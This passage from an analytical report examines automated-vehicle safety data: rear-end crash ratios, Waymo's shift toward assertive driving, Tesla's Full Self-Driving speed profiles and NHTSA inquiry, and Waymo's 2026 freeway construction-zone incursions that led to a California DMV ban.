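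The newer data look less favourable. Across all operators, Jang found that automated vehicles hit another vehicle from behind 0.12 times for every time they were hit from behind (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers the ratio is exactly 1, because every ordinary rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. If Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes divide in the same proportion as Jang's, other drivers hit its cars in about 78 of them. Human drivers would have been hit from behind in half of their 169, or about 85.

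By this rough estimate, people run into Waymo's cars about as often as they run into one another, and nearly all of the 48% reduction comes from Waymo's cars rarely hitting anyone. The estimate also depends on the allowance for unreported injuries. Without it, the human figure would be about 57, and Waymo's rate would be more than a third higher than that. The airbag counts include no such allowance, and they are again about equal, at roughly 30 for Waymo and 28 or 29 for human drivers.

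The evidence does not show that automated vehicles are hit from behind more often per mile than human-driven vehicles. However, a car that monitors the road constantly should need fewer sudden stops than a distracted driver, and so should be hit less often. If the rates are only equal, needless braking may be offsetting some of that advantage.

Jang checked whether the low ratio of 0.12 partly reflects extra rear-end crashes provoked by abrupt braking. The automated vehicle was stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles, and Jang concludes that the data do not show such a bias. The check seems weak, because a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so the lower percentage is compatible with more crashes of that kind.

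Other evidence is mixed. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) examined 322 crashes. The vehicle in front had already stopped in 33% of them and was slowing down in only 11%, but a stopped vehicle may have stopped unexpectedly a second before the crash. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* cites a study that found automated vehicles more vulnerable to rear-end collisions when driving themselves than when a person was driving. The comparison is useful because the vehicles are similar, but test drivers may take over in different traffic conditions from those they leave to the software.

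*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) suggests that human drivers may brake late because they are unsure whether an automated vehicle will yield. Its results concern junctions, but a car that signals a lane change and then hesitates could confuse the driver behind in the same way.

### What a matched case-control study adds

A case-control study compares crashes that happened in similar conditions, without using mileage. Jang describes one by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which matched 2,100 crashes involving automated vehicles or driver assistance with 35,113 involving human drivers. The automated group was less likely to crash in most of the matched scenarios, but it was 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

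Matching removes some obvious differences, but it can't fully replace data on how much each group drives. If a robotaxi fleet is unusually busy at dusk, it will have more crashes then for that reason alone. The study also groups automated vehicles with cars that a human was supervising. It therefore supports the general finding of fewer crashes but is poor evidence of how automated vehicles change lanes or whether their caution causes rear-end crashes.

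### Fault and cause

The law usually blames the driver behind for a rear-end crash, since that driver should have left enough room to stop. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but the car in front may still have been able to prevent the crash by driving differently. If an automated car brakes needlessly for a vehicle in the next lane and is hit from behind, its braking is one cause of the crash, even if the following driver pays for the damage.

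Teoh and colleagues separately judged which vehicle mainly contributed to each crash. Automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead in 3 of the 53 police-reportable rear-end crashes, but were definitely or possibly the main contributor in 7. The researchers therefore thought an automated vehicle might have been mainly responsible for at least four crashes in which it did not hit the vehicle ahead. That is a small share, though the data include supervised test driving and are based on accounts written by the companies.

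Those accounts may favour the companies. Jang had a language model read them to decide which vehicle hit the other. According to the damage records, the automated vehicle did so in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the damage records for the rear-end comparison.

Insurance claims are even more closely tied to blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage than the general driving population and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims data avoid some of the problems with police reports, but a liability claim succeeds only if the insured party is responsible, so a car that often led others to hit it could still have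 an excellent claims record.

### Why driver assistance needs its own statistics

Crash rates for vehicles with driver assistance depend on both the system and the person supervising it. IIHS points out that supervising is monotonous, which can reduce a driver's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A low crash rate might mean that the system chooses good gaps, or that drivers repeatedly intervene when it chooses bad ones.

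The reports are also less complete, because the maker of a privately owned car may never hear about a minor scrape that a robotaxi company can detect with its own sensors. Most of the reports involve Tesla, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Even with good mileage data, a fair comparison would have to match road types, since people use these systems heavily on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. These figures are therefore a poor substitute for the missing data on driverless cars on freeways.

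### Crashes that the automated vehicle never touches

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo vehicle. Suppose the automated car in the truck scene pulls out and stays at 25 m/s. The new follower brakes, and the next driver back, who is looking at a phone, hits the follower. Nothing touches the automated car, so the comparison would leave this crash out.

Waymo has a good reason to leave out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle. Police data on human drivers also omit untouched vehicles, so counting them only for Waymo would be unfair. But leaving them out for both is fair only if automated vehicles and human drivers cause such crashes equally often, and nobody knows whether they do. Automated vehicles could cause more of these crashes by braking needlessly or entering fast lanes slowly, or fewer by matching the speed of the new lane.

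Crash statistics also leave out the times a driver brakes hard and just avoids a collision, and the time everyone loses. Zheng and colleagues found a link between uneven speeds and rear-end crashes, so a traffic wave started by a lane change might cause a crash several minutes later and a kilometre further back, but the crash would not be traced to the lane change in any crash report.

Citywide crash totals would in principle include all of this harm, but Waymo's fleet is too small to affect them noticeably. In the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers covered about 4,400 miles in the same areas for every driverless Waymo mile. For now, NHTSA's reports may be more useful, because companies have had to include some crashes to which their vehicle allegedly contributed without making contact. Researchers could count these crashes separately, but they would find only those where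 somebody noticed the connection.

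## Reports from fleets in service: bolder driving and regulators' responses

Crash rates leave out mistakes that end without a collision, and Waymo's crash rates combine results from many versions of its software. Recall reports, regulators' letters and press accounts fill some of these gaps. One well-documented incident proves that a failure is possible, and an interview can reveal how a company weighs caution against progress. Neither shows how often a failure happens, because people report the lane changes that surprise them and there is no count of the others.

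### Why Waymo made its cars bolder

For years, Waymo's cars had a reputation for timidity. The Truth About Cars' *Thwarted on the On-ramp* (2018) describes one that failed to merge onto a freeway while the lane line was still broken, then exited in the same lane it had entered on. Bindley's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that on city streets, the cars waited at stop signs for anyone who arrived at the same time and readily let other drivers in. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger in San Francisco, spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, and until recently she would not take a Waymo downtown.

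Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, and most people would go round the truck, as Waymo's cars now do.

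Waiting can cause a large delay. Suppose the truck stays for three minutes and another car arrives behind the automated car every 20 seconds. If none of them can get past, the automated car loses 3 minutes and the eight cars behind it lose a total of 12 minutes. Going round the truck might slow an oncoming driver for a few seconds.

This is a good argument for leaving a blocked lane, but a blocked lane is much like one that ends, so leaving it is closer to a mandatory lane change than a discretionary one. The argument is weaker when the lane is only slow. In the truck scene, waiting for the faster car delays the automated car by little more than a second and holds up nobody else.

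### What witnesses saw and what critics say

In September 2025, Sophia Yen was driving behind two Waymo cars in a two-lane tunnel in San Francisco when both changed lanes at the same time, in a zigzag. She told Bindley that she had never seen anyone change lanes there, and compared the cars to an aggressive New York taxi. Her account does not give gaps or speeds or mention anyone braking, so the lane changes may have been safe, though they may also have been pointless. Two cars running the same software in the same traffic will tend to change lanes at the same moment, which could make the pair look more aggressive than either car would alone.

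Another reported incident is harder to defend. At a four-way stop in the Pacific Heights district, a Waymo car set off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later changed lanes without signalling. Not signalling saves no time and gives the vehicle behind in the new lane no warning, so assertiveness doesn't justify it. It may have been a fault. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents but said that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, which sometimes conflict. Bindley also reported in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* that the company had not set out to make its cars bend rules.

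Critics object that Waymo is giving up what made its cars trustworthy. Futurism argues that driving more like a human weakens the case that the cars are safer than humans. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian whom Bindley interviewed, was surprised when a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. Another San Francisco resident, Cossette Drossler, doesn't want to be stuck behind a car that stops fully on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust the software to judge when it is safe to skip a full stop. Jeffries, however, now takes Waymo cars downtown and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass closer to other cars than a person would.

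The critics are right to worry about predictability. People cut in closer ahead of Waymo cars than ahead of human drivers, perhaps because they expect the cars to make room. A software update can change how readily the cars do so across a whole fleet in days, with no visible sign on the outside. Some drivers will therefore keep expecting the cars to make room when they no longer do.

The crash record doesn't show whether bolder driving has led to more crashes. Waymo reported a total of 100 million driverless miles in December 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026, so more than half of the miles in its latest figures were probably driven after the cars became bolder. Its injury-crash rate over the whole period is still far below the human benchmark, so a severalfold increase is unlikely. But the record includes only 12 lateral injury crashes between vehicles, so even a doubling of their rate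 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Tesla's driving profiles

Waymo chooses one driving style for its passengers, whereas Tesla lets the driver choose a style for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a speed profile sets how fast the car drives and how often it makes discretionary lane changes. The table combines the manual with Tesla's release notes, as reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*.

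| Profile | Speed | Lane changing |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Higher than Sloth | Prefers slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | No specific description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than Hurry |

Tesla's FSD uses the slower "Sloth" profile by default for new owners. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that a gentle start helps new users build confidence, since many are alarmed when the car exceeds the speed limit soon after they switch the system on.

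The manual does not explain why the faster profiles change lanes more often. In MOBIL's terms, there are at least three possible reasons, and they affect other drivers differently. The car may be set to a higher target speed, to change lanes for a smaller advantage, or to accept a smaller gap.

A higher set speed alone can make a car overtake much more often. Suppose the vehicles in the right lane travel at 25 m/s, 200 m apart. A car set to 27 m/s catches one every 100 seconds, while a car set to 30 m/s catches one every 40 seconds. The faster car has reason to overtake two and a half times as often, even if it is just as careful about gaps. A lower threshold for changing lanes adds changes that gain little, which passengers may find tiresome. Only accepting a smaller gap necessarily takes room from the new follower on each lane change. Without knowing which of these settings Tesla alters,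 nobody can tell from the manual whether Mad Max is less courteous than Standard or just changes lanes more often.

Tesla has also combined speed and lane changing in a single profile. Drivers select it with the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which used to set a precise speed allowance. In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed that drivers would not regain the option to set a maximum speed, which he called an "anti-pattern", according to 快科技's Chinese-language report *车主诉求被拒！特斯拉砍掉FSD最高速度设置* (2026). Drivers therefore have no setting for going a little faster without weaving. The profile may also determine how much room the driver behind gets.

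### What US regulators asked Tesla

Tesla tested a version of its Mad Max mode in 2018 and withdrew it after public protest, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*. When Tesla released Mad Max in October 2025, the company reposted a message praising the mode for changing lanes "through traffic at an incredible pace", EVMagz reported.

That Jalopnik headline overstates what NHTSA did about the mode. The agency said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information, and that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). NHTSA's formal investigation was separate.

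NHTSA opened that investigation on October 7, 2025, to examine traffic violations by the system in about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most concerned running red lights or moving into opposing lanes. For the second type, the agency had 18 complaints, two crash reports from Tesla and two media reports. They describe cars that entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines while going straight or tried to enter a road the wrong way.

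Some of these cars appear to have changed lanes with little notice to the driver, and the system doesn't ask for confirmation first. The driver can cancel a lane change by switching off the indicator or taking over the steering, but the wheels reach the line about 1.7 seconds into a 5-second lane change. A driver who learns of the lane change only when the car starts to move across may be legally responsible for it without having had a fair chance to stop it.

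In December 2025, by which time it had 62 complaints, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked for a timeline of every alleged crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to include the lane the system planned to enter, when it switched on the indicator, what it told the driver and what the driver did. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

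In its letter, NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month with the system switched on, and gave it until February 23 to answer. Those figures would allow a rough estimate of complaints per mile, though an uncertain one, since many drivers never complain. But the letter doesn't mention speed profiles or request mileage by profile, so even complete answers might not show whether cars in Mad Max break more rules than cars in Chill.

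NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding on Mad Max. Transport Topics reports that the agency stepped up an older investigation in March 2026, but that investigation concerns how the system performs when visibility is poor for its cameras.

### The profiles in late 2026

A later copy of the manual, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, still lists all five profiles, but Tesla does not offer all of them everywhere. When Australian owners received the new software in June 2026, The Driven listed Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry but not Mad Max.

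European authorities have objected to the system's speeds and its name. Sweden urged the EU not to approve it across the bloc unless Tesla stopped letting cars exceed posted limits, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. In October, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). It kept the old name in the United States. The objections to the system's driving concern speed rather than the extra lane changes, perhaps because a speed limit is much easier to enforce than courtesy.

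### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that on April 11 and 19, 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures.

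On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into an adjacent lane closed for construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger on what was probably one of these trips, wrote in a post that SFist (2026) quoted that the car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it, and that he "felt utterly helpless". Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles.

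The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. According to the recall report, the cars first returned to freeways on June 25. Public service seems to have resumed later, since Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the restart on July 29. A day later, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected the cars back on Bay Area freeways within days.

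The return lasted little more than three months. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 came upon a traffic break, in which police slow traffic and hold it behind patrol cars while someone clears the road ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved to block the gap, and the car eventually returned to the stopped lane. The California Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so the officers had to improvise.

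On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, both in commercial service and in testing. A spokesman told KQED that this posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the traffic break also contributed to the decision.

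The order became public on November 17, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere in the United States. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Service on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) describes the halt outside California as temporary while Waymo evaluates performance. As of early December, there were no reports that freeway rides had resumed.

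The California DMV imposed its order six days after the Burlingame incident, while NHTSA took eight weeks from opening its Tesla investigation to send the company questions. The cases are not equivalent, though, because a Tesla has a driver who is supposed to catch mistakes, and the DMV had already seen Waymo try one remedy.

### An empty lane may be a closed one

Most of the freeway incidents provide little evidence about how well Waymo's cars make discretionary lane changes. The table lists what the cars did separately from what probably went wrong.

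| Date in 2026 | Cars | What they did | Probable failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 | Passed ramp-closure signs | Did not recognise the closure |
| May 18 | 7 | Drove between cones into a closed lane | Did not recognise the closure, gave too much weight to other hazards, or both |
| November 5 | 3 | Entered a construction closure | No published cause, but similar to the earlier cases |
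| November 6 | 1 | Tried to pass a traffic break | Probably did not recognise that police were holding the traffic |

The May incident is partly a failure of judgement. The recall report attributes it to the software missing the closure and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", but doesn't name those hazards. If a car left an open lane to avoid some lesser danger and ended up among construction workers, its mistake was closer to overcaution than to boldness.

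The traffic break comes closest to a bad discretionary choice, since the car tried to leave a stationary queue for a clear road. Waymo does not publish its lane-change rule, but the move would look attractive under MOBIL. The car's acceleration in the stopped queue was zero, and on the empty road beyond it could accelerate at about 1 m/s². No new follower would be inconvenienced, and the driver behind in the queue would gain room. With the threshold of 0.1 m/s² from the truck scene, the move would meet MOBIL's criterion for both an egoistic and an altruistic driver.

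A more polite or cautious setting would therefore not have helped. A closed lane is usually the emptiest on the road, so software that assesses only vehicles and gaps will rate it as ideal. The software must first establish that the lane is open to the car. The Tesla complaints about opposing lanes probably belong in this group too, because a system set to overtake less often must still identify which way traffic runs in each lane.

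There is also no published evidence that Waymo's "confidently assertive" style caused the freeway incidents. Ludwick was describing city driving, and the recall report does not mention a change of style. A bolder car might be quicker to try a gap beside a patrol car, but that is a guess from a single video in which the car hesitated.

### Isolated or recurring?

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV found a pattern of "recurrent incursions". Both descriptions could be accurate. The 16 cars that entered construction zones did so on only four dates. Since every car runs much the same software and is likely to repeat the same mistake, the failures may be rare per mile but common whenever the fleet meets a particular kind of closure.

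The rate of incursions cannot be calculated from these reports because Waymo has not published a separate total for freeway miles. If its cars drove 1 million freeway miles in this period, 16 incursions would be one every 62,500 miles, while at 20 million miles they would be one every 1.25 million. A background paper from the California State Assembly puts the company's driving in the state at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, but all of that came before public freeway service began.

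The share of cars that entered a closure among all those that reached it would be a more useful measure here than miles. Three cars entering the Burlingame closure would be a much lower failure rate if 100 others had stayed out than if only those three had reached it. Similarly, Yen's story about the tunnel would be easier to judge if Waymo published how many discretionary lane changes its cars make, how much time they save and how often the new follower has to brake.

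Even without a mileage figure, the November 5 incident is still strong evidence that the remedy was incomplete. Waymo had told NHTSA that every car capable of driverless operation had the remedy by June 29, but three cars entered a closure four months later. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there was no collision, so the incident would not appear in a crash rate.

The DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways, and it has set no date for their return. These conditions fit the failures that led to the order, but they do not cover how much room a car leaves the vehicle behind it in the new lane, or how much time a lane change must save to be worth making. Waymo could therefore meet them without changing how its cars make discretionary lane changes.
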